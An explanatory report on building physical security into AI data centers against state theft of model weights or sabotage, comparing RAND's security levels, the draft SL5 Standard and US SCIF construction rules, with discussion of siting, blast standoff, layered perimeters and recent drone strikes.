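# Building security into AI data centers during design and construction, or adding it afterward

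## What does it mean to build security into a data center?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. An owner who wants to protect one against a foreign intelligence service can build security in from the start or add it afterward. Building it in means deciding during planning what the site, walls, builders and hardware must withstand. Adding it afterward, or retrofitting, means building for cost and speed and strengthening the site later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines the subject as the security that depends on decisions in planning, constructing and operating such a site, and excludes decisions about how to develop or deploy the models. People in the field disagree about how much of that security the early decisions permanently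 determine.

### What a state could steal or break

Training adjusts an AI model's parameters using enormous amounts of data. The resulting numbers, called model weights, determine what the model can do, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, explains why stealing a model is so much cheaper than training one. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, along with the data collection and research behind the model. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which can perhaps be inferred from the weights, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models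 of its time leaked irretrievably.

A model's owner also can't control a stolen copy. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security called the SL5 Task Force, pointed out in a talk to AI safety researchers and policymakers that a thief can remove the safety training a developer added before release (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*).

The size of a model's weights favors the defender. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of its time, take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or read them out over the telephone, and moving them through a network takes time and leaves traces. A building can therefore help keep them secret. Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect because, as Thiergart notes, a few lines of code may be enough to give one away. Weights do exist in more than one place, though. During a long training run, the computers regularly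 save checkpoints from which the run can restart after a fault, and Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that every checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

A rival may want to sabotage an AI developer's training more than to steal its models. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, progress could speed up so sharply that a few lost weeks would decide who leads. A state whose own models were about as good would then gain little from stealing its rival's weights and a great deal from spoiling the rival's training run, perhaps with a fault too gradual to notice. Her argument rests on a forecast, and she concedes that nobody knows whether the victim would need days or months to recover. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), her later work with the Task Force, has the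 same central concern. It names a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as the main case for its measures and cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

The design of the building depends on which of these threats the owner puts first. A thief has to get data out, so walls, shielding and limits on outgoing traffic all help stop him. A saboteur can do damage from the cooling plant or the power supply without going near the weights. RAND's researchers considered only theft. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the integrity of the models and the availability of the systems, and they let the choice of construction rules depend on which threat the owner ranks highest.

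### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each can stop. Its team interviewed about thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and then wrote a benchmark of protective measures to match each class. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

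| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | What RAND's benchmark adds around the machines |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | The ordinary data centers of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
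| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | A ban on devices near the weights, protection against eavesdropping, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware from extremely reliable sources only |

The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attack as an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that their state has built up over decades. To defend against such an attack, RAND's team called for eight independent layers of security,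 compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL5 list is therefore a considered compromise among specialists, and nobody has tried it out on a working AI data center. In 2024, RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were around the end of SL2 and the start of SL3, with a few perhaps beginning on SL4.

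RAND's team also wrote that SL5 would mean rethinking how companies build data centers, and that parts of this work might take years. They generally advised organizations to finish one level before paying for the next. But they advised any organization that must climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest high-level measures now, alongside the easy ones.

### The parts of a data center and the order of building them

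OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, costs $32 billion in construction and computing equipment, and takes about two years to build, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these projects. The site holds several large buildings. Each building's outer structure is called the shell, and the rooms inside that hold the computing equipment are called data halls. Builders pack the AI chips into cabinets called racks and often install a group of racks as one connected unit, called a pod. One widely used rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

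At that density, air cannot carry the heat away fast enough, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes its heat to water, which flows out of the hall to large outdoor chillers. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup. Networks link the chips to one another and the building to the outside, and a separate management network lets technicians control the machines remotely. All this makes the hall harder to secure, because water, power, data and people have to pass through its walls, and each opening (called a penetration in secure construction) needs its own protection. Owners also cannot rely on secrecy, because the chillers are easy to spot in satellite images.

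A project passes through the same stages almost everywhere, and the choices narrow at each one.

**Site selection.** Developers choose data center sites largely for access to power. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* cites figures from the property firm JLL that put the average wait for a grid connection in the United States at four years. A developer who has secured a plot with power is therefore unlikely to give it up just because the halls would be too close to a public road. After the purchase, the distance between the halls and the neighbors is more or less fixed.

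During design, the architects decide which halls may hold model weights, where people enter and what is on the other side of each wall. At this stage, a change only requires redrawing the plan. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues want security to inform both the choice of site and the layout.

Building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to Electrical Contractor. Shielding is easiest to put inside the structure before the walls, floor and roof are finished. The Abilene site had around 3,000 workers from multiple organizations in July 2025, and Epoch AI notes that vetting everyone on such a project is hard. An owner can inspect the finished shell later, but can only watch the builders during construction.

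During **fit-out**, contractors install racks, pipes and cables. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. Chip makers must design security features into the silicon long before they sell it, so a customer who first raises security needs at delivery can choose only from existing chips.

**Testing.** Before handover, the builder runs the power system under an artificial load, cuts the supply to see whether the backup takes over, and checks the cooling, as Giga Energy's *How Giga Builds AI-Ready Data Centers* describes. This is also a convenient time to test a secure enclosure, because a failure won't yet delay anyone's training run.

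**Operation.** From here on, anyone who wants to open a wall has to work around running machines.

The options that close at each stage are not equally hard to reopen. An owner can reopen some with money, for example by adding guards or by buying the next field if its owner will sell. Others can be reopened only by stopping the computers, which is expensive because the computers are most of the investment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. A few things, such as a crew's conduct, can be checked only by inspection once the crew has gone home.

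Developers have strong reasons to hurry. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its value. That estimate is for delays in permits and grid connections, but a security review that held up the opening for a year would cost the owner just as much.

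### The SL5 Standard and its claim about retrofits

Grunewald and Gershovich found no security standard specifically for AI data centers, and in July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published only a first public draft of a threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The SL5 Task Force had set out to fill part of the gap on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, incubated the group in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, leads the Task Force with Thiergart. By the time it published, the Task Force had about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from the leading AI laboratories and data center operators. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity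 director of the US National Security Agency, but state that contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

The resulting SL5 Standard is dated March 2026 and labeled "Preliminary Draft," version 0.1. It consists of 43 controls, each supplementing an entry in NIST's general catalogue of security measures, and a chapter on facilities that adapts the US rules for rooms holding the most closely guarded intelligence. The draft deliberately omits much of what SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues started with whatever has a long lead time, such as construction, hardware procurement and building a trained and vetted organization, and left the rest for later versions.

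The Task Force chose this order because it wants laboratories to have the option of running at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Anything that takes longer than six months to build must therefore exist before the decision, and a shell takes 18 to 24 months. The schedule is already tight. Construction has taken from just over a year to about 3.6 years at the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). At those speeds, a project that broke ground in October 2026 would open between late 2027 and the spring of 2030.

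Thiergart and colleagues draw their central claim from this, that these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent." They state it in the preface without an example of a failed upgrade or a comparison of costs, so for now it is the judgment of experienced people who founded a group to get early work started. The claim is only about upgrades made on short notice, so a successful upgrade that took five months would count against it, but one that took three years would not. It also covers chips and staff as well as buildings, so a perfectly shielded hall with the wrong hardware would still miss the deadline.

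Grunewald and Gershovich make a milder claim, that installing security features at the outset is "simpler, more cost-effective, and sometimes necessary" compared with retrofitting them after design and construction. An owner could agree that it is simpler and more cost-effective, yet still decide to build fast and accept the extra expense and difficulty of retrofitting. But "sometimes necessary" implies that certain protections can't be added later.

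Both claims can be true, but they lead to different advice for a company that already owns a finished data center. If IAPS is right and the Task Force is too pessimistic, the company should identify the few protections it can no longer add and budget for the rest. If the Task Force is right, budgeting is not enough, because the work has to begin well before anyone is sure it is needed. Choosing between the claims requires checking, for each protection, whether it can still be added to a finished building, how many months that would take, and how long the computers would be idle.

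## Which protections are settled by the site and the layout?

The land is the first thing an owner commits to, and the floor plan comes next.

### What comes with the land

The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), a short guide from a trade body for the security industry, recommends that security staff help choose a site before anyone buys land or signs a lease. They should consider the threats to the location, its present and future neighbors and its jurisdiction, and whether it can meet the required standards "without undue reliance on excessive or cost prohibitive compensating measures." The association thus accepts that an owner can often spend money to make up for a poor site. For each feature of a plot, an owner therefore needs to know how much that would cost and whether anyone else has to agree.

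Neighboring land is the hardest part of a site to compensate for, because someone else owns it. A warehouse beside the fence may be harmless when the site is bought, then be sold a year later to someone who can watch every delivery from a window. Close neighbors can also pick up stray signals from the equipment more easily, though distance is only one of several defenses against that. An owner can buy a belt of land around the site, or the right to restrict what others build there. Both are cheaper before the data center is built, while the seller doesn't yet know how badly the buyer needs them.

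A neighbor's enemies can also put a site at risk. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, is under construction near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Iran has targeted the base in the war that began in February 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the data center, with a map that purported to show its location.

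At an ordinary American site, the things to check include busy roads, chemical plants and trees that block the guards' view, according to Searles and Hoppel's *Holistic Data Center Security Design*, a guide from the engineering firm IMEG. The guide also says that data centers in cities face more deliberate threats than rural ones, but police and firefighters can reach them sooner. Many owners now convert existing city buildings to save time, and so accept the street and neighbors that come with them.

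Following the US rules for intelligence facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require a response to an alarm within 15 minutes where staff lock secret material in approved containers, and within five minutes where they leave it out. Nobody can lock away model weights that are loaded into running chips, so the five-minute limit seems right for a data hall. A police car averaging 60 miles an hour covers five miles in that time. Few sites chosen for their grid connection will have officers waiting that close, so the owner needs guards on site. Guards are expensive, but the owner can hire them at any time, so slow response is one of the easier weaknesses to fix.

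Power lines, water mains and fiber cables reach the site over land that the owner usually doesn't control. The Security Industry Association recommends multiple independent utility feeds, but two cables in the same trench fail together, so someone has to check where each one runs. The owner chooses the routes between buildings on the same campus. Thiergart and colleagues require hardened, alarmed conduit for all traffic that the machines holding weights send outside the protected area, even when it is encrypted. The conduit may be a few meters long if those machines are in adjoining halls, but it could run for a mile if they are at opposite ends of a campus, and guards have to watch all of it.

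The gate also needs land. To inspect trucks properly, guards need room for trucks to line up off the public road and for a refused truck to turn around before it reaches the barrier.

### Distance from a vehicle bomb

Standoff, or setback, is the distance between a bomb and the building it threatens. The National Research Council's *Blast Effects on Buildings and People* (2003), a primer for designers of US federal offices, treats standoff as one of the two most important protections. The other is controlling and inspecting vehicles.

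The blast pressure on a building rises with the size of the charge and falls quickly with distance. Engineers combine the two in a scaled distance, $Z = R/W^{1/3}$, where $R$ is the distance and $W$ is the charge's TNT-equivalent weight. Two explosions with the same $Z$ produce about the same peak pressure. Because $Z$ depends on the cube root of $W$, a building twice as far from the road can face a charge eight times as heavy at about the same peak pressure.

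The official figures in *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Distances*, a table for emergency planners, follow this rule closely. If the suspected bomb is in a sedan, everyone must leave buildings within 320 feet. For an SUV or van, which can carry twice as much explosive, the distance is 400 feet. Under the rule, doubling the explosive should multiply the distance by the cube root of two, about 1.26, and 320 times 1.26 is 403.

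According to a note on the similar *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Chart* (2021), the inner distance reflects the ability of typical US commercial construction to resist severe damage or collapse, although buildings vary a great deal. If one data hall is 320 feet from the road and an identical one is 100 feet away, the scaling rule implies that a charge only 3 percent as heavy would put the same pressure on the nearer hall. Each vehicle also has an outer distance, 1,900 feet for the sedan, and anyone closer than that should be indoors and away from windows. A data center's chillers and generators stand outdoors, well inside that distance, so a hall could survive a car bomb and still lose its cooling.

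Keeping clear ground around a building takes a lot of land. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A square, single-story building that size covers a little over two acres. Adding 100 feet of clear ground on every side brings the plot to six acres, and 320 feet brings it to 21. The 875-acre Stargate site in Abilene has room for that, but a converted warehouse in a city does not.

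An owner short of land can strengthen the building instead. The National Research Council's primer compares the setbacks needed by ordinary buildings, buildings strengthened later and buildings designed to resist blast. Strengthening an existing building reduces the setback it needs, but the primer notes practical limits on hardening a general-purpose building against very large bombs. It concludes that the most effective protection is to keep the bomb as far away as possible. Vehicle barriers are easy to add later if there is ground to put them on.

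The US government has faced this problem with its embassies. After the bombings of the US embassy and the Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, the State Department adopted a setback of 100 feet for new embassies. Existing ones mostly stayed where they were, and in 1998 a truck bomb exploded beside the embassy in Nairobi, which had no such setback. Congress made the 100-foot setback law the following year. Many old embassies on city streets had no room for it, so the department had to build new ones on larger plots, often far from the center of town.

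The review board found, in a passage the National Research Council quotes, that the Nairobi embassy's five-story concrete frame suffered little structural damage, but the blast "reduced much of the interior to rubble." A standard that requires only that the building stay up is therefore too weak for a data hall, where most of the money is in the machines. The embassy program relied on strong construction as well as distance, because 100 feet is less than a third of the separation the planning table gives for an ordinary building facing a car bomb.

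This matters mainly to an owner who fears sabotage, since a thief wants the machines intact. But a thief on foot also has to cross the open ground, which gives cameras more time to detect him.

### From the fence to the rack

Security in depth means nesting several boundaries, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces others. Thiergart and colleagues want these layers to raise the chance of catching an intruder before he reaches a Red Zone, their term for an area where staff may process or store the most closely protected information. Black Zones are areas with no network path to that information, and one building can contain both kinds of zone.

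A plan for one AI data center might look like this. The hall entries and the shielded racks follow Thiergart and colleagues, and the rest is ordinary practice.

| Boundary | Who may pass | What detects an intruder | What delays one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Staff, expected contractors, drivers whose vehicles guards have checked | Fence sensors, cameras | The fence, vehicle barriers, open ground |
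| Building | People with work to do inside | Guards, door alarms, badge records | Outer walls, locked doors |
| Hall (Red Zone) | People with the highest vetting, in pairs, and anyone they escort | Sensors at every entry, motion detectors | A continuous wall, a vestibule with interlocking doors |
| Cage, a locked enclosure inside the hall | People assigned to that equipment | Door alarms, cameras | Locked mesh or partitions |
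| Rack | A technician with an approved task | Tamper switches, maintenance log | A locked, shielded cabinet |

Detection and delay only work together. Suppose an intruder needs six minutes to reach the equipment: one to get from the fence to the building, two to get through the outer door, two to enter the hall and one to open the cage. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, guards who need five minutes arrive with a minute to spare. If the first working sensor is on the hall door, the intruder needs only three more minutes and the guards arrive two minutes late, even though the walls are just as strong. Sensors are easy to add to a finished site, so an owner with a thick building and a poor fence can still gain a lot from better detection at the edge, as long as there is some ground between the fence and the wall.

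The layers also have to fail independently. If each of three layers catches an intruder four times out of five, and their failures are independent, an intruder gets past all three once in 125 attempts. If one forged badge opens all three doors, they work as a single layer, and the intruder gets through once in five attempts. RAND's team therefore counted only independent layers.

The arithmetic doesn't apply to an employee with a valid badge, because the doors are supposed to open for him. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require at least two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times. Everyone without the highest clearance, including suppliers, needs a constant escort and a log of what they did. Each entrance and exit has a vestibule with sensors that detect two people trying to pass on one badge. An owner can introduce the two-person rule within weeks of having enough vetted staff.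 A vestibule takes up floor space in front of a door, which is easier to reserve in a plan than to find later in a corridor full of pipes.

Owners don't need the same level of protection in every space. Under a specification from ISO (2018), the international standards body, since replaced by a 2024 edition, the designer assigns each space in a data center one of four protection classes. A space must meet all of its class's requirements against intruders, fire and other hazards, so a room with an excellent lock but poor fire protection gets only the class its fire protection meets. The specification covers forced and secret entry but leaves electromagnetic matters to other standards.

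### Separate routes for people, parts and waste

A corridor is only as restricted as the least trusted person who regularly uses it. If cleaners take the trash out through the lobby that leads to the data hall, people with no clearance have an everyday reason to stand beside the innermost door, and a guard can't tell a spy from someone waiting for the elevator. The plans still show a building boundary around the hall, but in practice only the hall door keeps them out. The same happens when delivery drivers, office visitors and chip technicians share an entrance.

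A careful plan gives each flow its own way in and out. Deliveries arrive at a dock on the outer wall, where staff open and check them before anything moves toward the hall. The National Research Council calls for screening at loading docks, mailrooms, and public entrances, and comprehensive screening wherever vehicles park or unload underneath or inside an occupied building. Waste needs checking on the way out, because a storage drive hidden in a trash bag can hold terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for data transfers from the most protected machines when the transfer exceeds a set network limit. Someone has to carry those drives through the building, so the plan needs a route for them that nobody else uses.

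Cooling and power are the hardest flows to separate. Pumps, heat exchangers, switchgear and batteries need regular maintenance from outside specialists. If the equipment is inside the Red Zone, each visit requires a cleared escort. If it is in a service area on the other side of the wall, the specialists never enter, and only pipes and cables cross the boundary. Moving a pump room after completion would mean rerouting the coolant of a working hall, and until that is done, the owner can only pay for more escorts. Owners should therefore get this part of the layout right during design, even if strict security is years away.

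The layout also largely determines where the Red Zone ends. An architect who groups the halls that may one day hold weights can leave the rest of the site under ordinary rules. If the weights are scattered among general-purpose halls, the owner must protect all of those halls or move the machines.

### Perimeters that arrive late

Owners often get even perimeter security wrong the first time. Amy Dunton, who runs a security firm and co-chairs an association's subcommittee on perimeters, gathered complaints from operators, installers and manufacturers. She reports in *Securing Data Centers* (2025) that many data centers spend 5 percent or less of their construction budget on physical security, and that the largest companies sometimes spend less than 1 percent. Designers copy specifications from other industries or older data centers. As a result, some cameras meant to recognize faces are mounted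 18 feet up, and some license plate readers are set at angles that make it impossible to read a plate. Some perimeter systems aren't working when the data center opens, so the owner relies on temporary measures until they are fixed.

Dunton traces part of the trouble to divided responsibility. Fences, gates and bollards usually belong to the construction contract, while cameras, alarms and door readers belong to the security contract, and often nobody has the job of making them work together. Subcontractors also substitute cheaper parts, which the owner may discover only after the warranty has run out. Phased construction makes matters worse, because owners now open one hall while builders are still working on the next, and the outer fence does not separate the construction crew from the live computers. Dunton recommends zoned access, temporary cameras and a clear line between the live and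 unfinished areas.

Dunton's paper has no survey figures, and an association of security companies has an interest in larger security budgets. A small percentage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because power and cooling for AI chips cost so much that even a generous security budget can be a small share. The specific failures are more convincing, since operators have nothing to gain by inventing problems such as a badly mounted camera. Dunton writes that cuts to security "reappear as retrofits and operational pain." This supports the view that late work is wasteful, but it also means that owners do carry out such retrofits, at least for cameras, gates and door readers.

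### What the drone strikes changed

Fences and setbacks from the road do not protect a data center against attack from the air. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Nearly 60 online services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. The strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that by September, Amazon had concluded that it could not restore the data held only at two of the sites.

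Data centers have also been attacked in the war in Ukraine. A Russian attack on September 23 destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation, reports that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers owned by the Russian internet company Yandex and hit another owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

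Both the UAE and Russia responded by revising their plans, and both distinguished between finished and unfinished buildings. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE is rethinking its planned ten-square-mile AI campus. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will probably go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest will probably be spread over several sites, perhaps partly underground. Officials are also considering air defenses and blast-resistant concrete. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final decision.

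Russia's digital ministry has approved recommendations that operators of existing data centers make them harder to see from the air and build layered defenses around them, and that strategic data centers still under construction go underground or into bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*. Cybernews' *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers* adds that designers of new sites must protect the halls, cooling and power supplies against shock waves and shrapnel. Some operators have already put up anti-drone netting. One Russian investor, quoted in TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026), guessed that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a facility. Nobody has yet published evidence of how well such measures work on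 a data center.

In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker company, says a new hardened bunker costs over $2,000 per square foot, twice the price of building above ground. He expects it to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data center. Hall sells bunkers, so he has no reason to exaggerate the cost or the delay. An owner can hang nets over a finished hall in weeks, but has to decide to build underground before construction starts because a finished hall can't be moved there.

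The cheapest protection against bombs is to keep copies of the data in another region, as the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones. This saved most of MiroHost's customers. But each extra copy of model weights is one more that could be stolen, and each extra site needs its own fence, guards and vetted staff. Dispersing a campus also conflicts with the plan of Thiergart and colleagues, under which each group of weight-holding machines stays in one facility and only a limited amount of data can leave it over the network. They acknowledge that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under that limit.

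## What do the construction rules for classified rooms require?

Thiergart and colleagues adapted most of their building rules from the US government's rules for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) facilities, or SCIFs. A SCIF is a room or a whole building where officials and contractors handle SCI, which is intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate approval to see. According to the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a manual for military builders, only SCI needs a SCIF, and ordinary Top Secret papers don't.

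The Director of National Intelligence set the policy in May 2010 in Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705. The general standard, ICS 705-1, followed that September as the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). It is only nine pages long, and details such as wallboard thickness are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Version 1.5.1, from July 2021, still seems to be current, since Brown, Ramirez and Bonham (2026), of the engineering firm AECOM, were teaching from it in *Concept to Clearance* in March 2026.

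### A closed box that shows damage

The boundary of a SCIF includes its floor and ceiling as well as its walls, doors and windows, and it has to resist both forced and covert entry. Under ICS 705-1, builders must attach the walls, floor and ceiling permanently to one another, and any unauthorized hole must leave visible evidence. They can't anchor a wall to a raised floor or a false ceiling, and the space beneath a raised floor or above a false ceiling has to meet the same standard. Many data halls have raised floors for cables and cooling, so an intruder could crawl under a partition built on top of the floor tiles.

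The walls are fairly ordinary. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests three layers of gypsum board on studs, one outside and two inside, with sound-absorbing fill between them and sealant along the edges. Workers finish and paint the whole wall from the true floor to the true ceiling, which makes a later patch easier to spot. If staff leave SCI unlocked and the SCIF has no outer layers of security, the center suggests adding steel mesh or half-inch plywood. For SCIFs abroad, it expects these stronger walls to resist forced entry for five minutes. Existing brick or concrete walls are also acceptable if they are as strong.

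Concrete walls in a data hall may therefore already meet this part of the rules. The roof may not, because floors and ceilings must be as resistant to entry as the walls, and many large industrial buildings have roofs of thin metal decking.

### Openings in the box

The center wants as few penetrations of the boundary as possible. Electrical power should enter at a single point. Utilities that serve other parts of the building can't pass through the SCIF without special approval. Metal pipes may also need a nonconducting section or grounding, because they can carry stray signals out of the room.

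The rule for air ducts is based on the size of a person. An opening larger than 96 square inches and at least six inches across in both directions needs fixed steel bars or a grille. Builders must also include a hatch so inspectors can check that the bars are still there.

The rules allow builders to install spare conduits for future cables if they pack the conduits with sound-absorbing material and cap them. So an owner who expects to need more cables can make the holes while the wall is being built.

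A SCIF has one main entrance, with a high-security combination lock and a separate system for checking people during the day. That system must check two of three credentials: a badge, a personal code, or a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. It may admit no more than one unauthorized person in 10,000. Emergency exits must not open from outside, and their alarms stay on around the clock. Roll-up doors, which a data hall needs for rack deliveries, are allowed if they are steel, bolted on both sides and alarmed. Windows should be few or absent, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry.

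Most SCIFs must also limit how much sound escapes. At the basic level, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as video conference rooms, need a higher level, at which even very loud sounds are faint or inaudible outside. These levels guard against accidental overhearing, and the center states that they are not meant to stop deliberate interception with technical equipment. A closed storage area where nobody discusses secrets has no sound requirement.

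### Alarms, guards and what counts as open storage

An intrusion detection system must protect a SCIF whenever nobody is inside. It needs switches on the doors, motion sensors in the areas an intruder could reasonably reach, and 24 hours of backup power. To test the sensors, a technician walks four steps at one step a second, pauses, and repeats this throughout the room from different directions. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. If the system breaks down, cleared staff must occupy the room, or guards must watch the whole outside of it, until the system works again.

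The system must also produce no more than one false alarm every 30 days in each separately monitored area. This limit could be hard to meet in a data hall, where powerful fans move hot air around and long rows of racks block a sensor's view. An owner would probably need sensors in every aisle, and each one could cause false alarms.

Guards normally have 15 minutes to respond where material is locked up ("closed storage") and five where it is left out ("open storage"). They get 15 minutes for open storage too if the official in charge accepts that the site has security in depth. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as security in depth.

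A running data hall most closely resembles open storage, so under the US rules a fence and a guarded gate could qualify it for a 15-minute response limit and a plain gypsum wall. Thiergart and colleagues keep the five-minute limit and don't mention the longer one. The five-minute limit is better for protecting model weights, because 15 minutes is a long time for a state's agents to be alone with the machines.

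### How a SCIF gets approved

A room that meets all these requirements is still not a SCIF. Accreditation is a formal decision by an accrediting official, a government officer who has the authority to approve such rooms. The process starts before anyone draws a plan:

1. An accrediting official agrees to sponsor the project. For a SCIF run by the military, the sponsoring command must also get "concept approval," which certifies that there is a clear operational need and that no existing SCIF can meet it.
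2. A site security manager, who is responsible for security throughout the project, prepares a checklist, a risk assessment and a construction security plan. The official must approve the plan before the owner awards a building contract.
3. A government specialist in stray signals reviews the design and recommends any shielding. ICS 705-1 advises installing it during the original construction, because adding it later costs significantly more.
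4. During construction, the site security manager inspects the work periodically and reports any departure from the plan within three business days.
5. The manager then submits the test results and a detailed description of the finished room, called the fixed facility checklist. The official can accredit the SCIF or refuse.

Brown and colleagues include an interim accreditation stage before final approval, while workers install computers and furniture. Inspections continue after final approval, and the owner must test the alarms twice a year.

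The official has a lot of discretion. If a site can't follow the standard method, the official can accept a mitigation, which is another method that provides at least the same protection. If no mitigation does, the head of the agency can grant a waiver, but other agencies then no longer have to accept the SCIF as their own. An agency also needs a waiver to exceed the standard. Brown and colleagues advise designers to tell contractors to "build to the drawings," not to build to ICD 705. This makes sense because a contractor can't know in advance which options the official will choose.

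Accreditation may not be permanent. In January 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence ordered agencies to upgrade older SCIFs by the end of 2028.

### What the SL5 Standard changes

Thiergart and colleagues use an "applicable subset" of these rules, which depends on the threats the owner prioritizes. Their facilities chapter doesn't list the rules in each subset, so the owner has to work out which rules apply.

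They also take the idea of red and black areas from SCIF practice. All equipment on the SL5 Network, their name for a network with no connection to the outside world, must be inside a Red Zone, and so must anyone using it. Red Zones therefore include the data halls and even a researcher's desk in San Francisco if it connects to the network. One company could have Red Zones in a few enormous halls and many ordinary offices hundreds of miles apart.

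Pumps and chillers may qualify for a Black Zone, an area with no network path to protected information, if their controls are separate from the computers in the hall. A chiller whose controller gets temperature readings directly from those computers shares a network with them and belongs in the Red Zone. The owner must then either separate the controls or treat the cooling plant like the hall. Applicants for an ordinary SCIF already have to list every outside connection to its building systems, including remote monitoring.

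| | US rules for SCIFs | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Protected information | SCI | AI models that the company selects for SL5 protection, and related secrets |
| Who accredits | A government accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Who may enter without an escort | People with government approval for SCI | People with the company's highest clearance, in pairs |
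| Windows | As few as possible | None, unless a safety code requires them |
| Entry vestibules | Where practical | At every entrance and exit |
| Shielding against stray signals | Where the government specialist recommends it | In every Red Zone |
| Guard response, open storage | 5 minutes, or 15 with outer layers of security | 5 minutes |

The SL5 Standard is at least as strict as the government's rules on the building itself, but it relies on weaker substitutes for the people who vet staff and approve the building.

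A company can't grant government clearances, so Thiergart and colleagues define five private levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Vetting ranges from baseline checks at the lowest level to interviews with the candidate and references at the top two. Monitoring also increases with each level, and people at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The Task Force calls this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but lists as an open question whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. A company can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's contacts with a foreign service, and interviews alone seem unlikely to make up for that.

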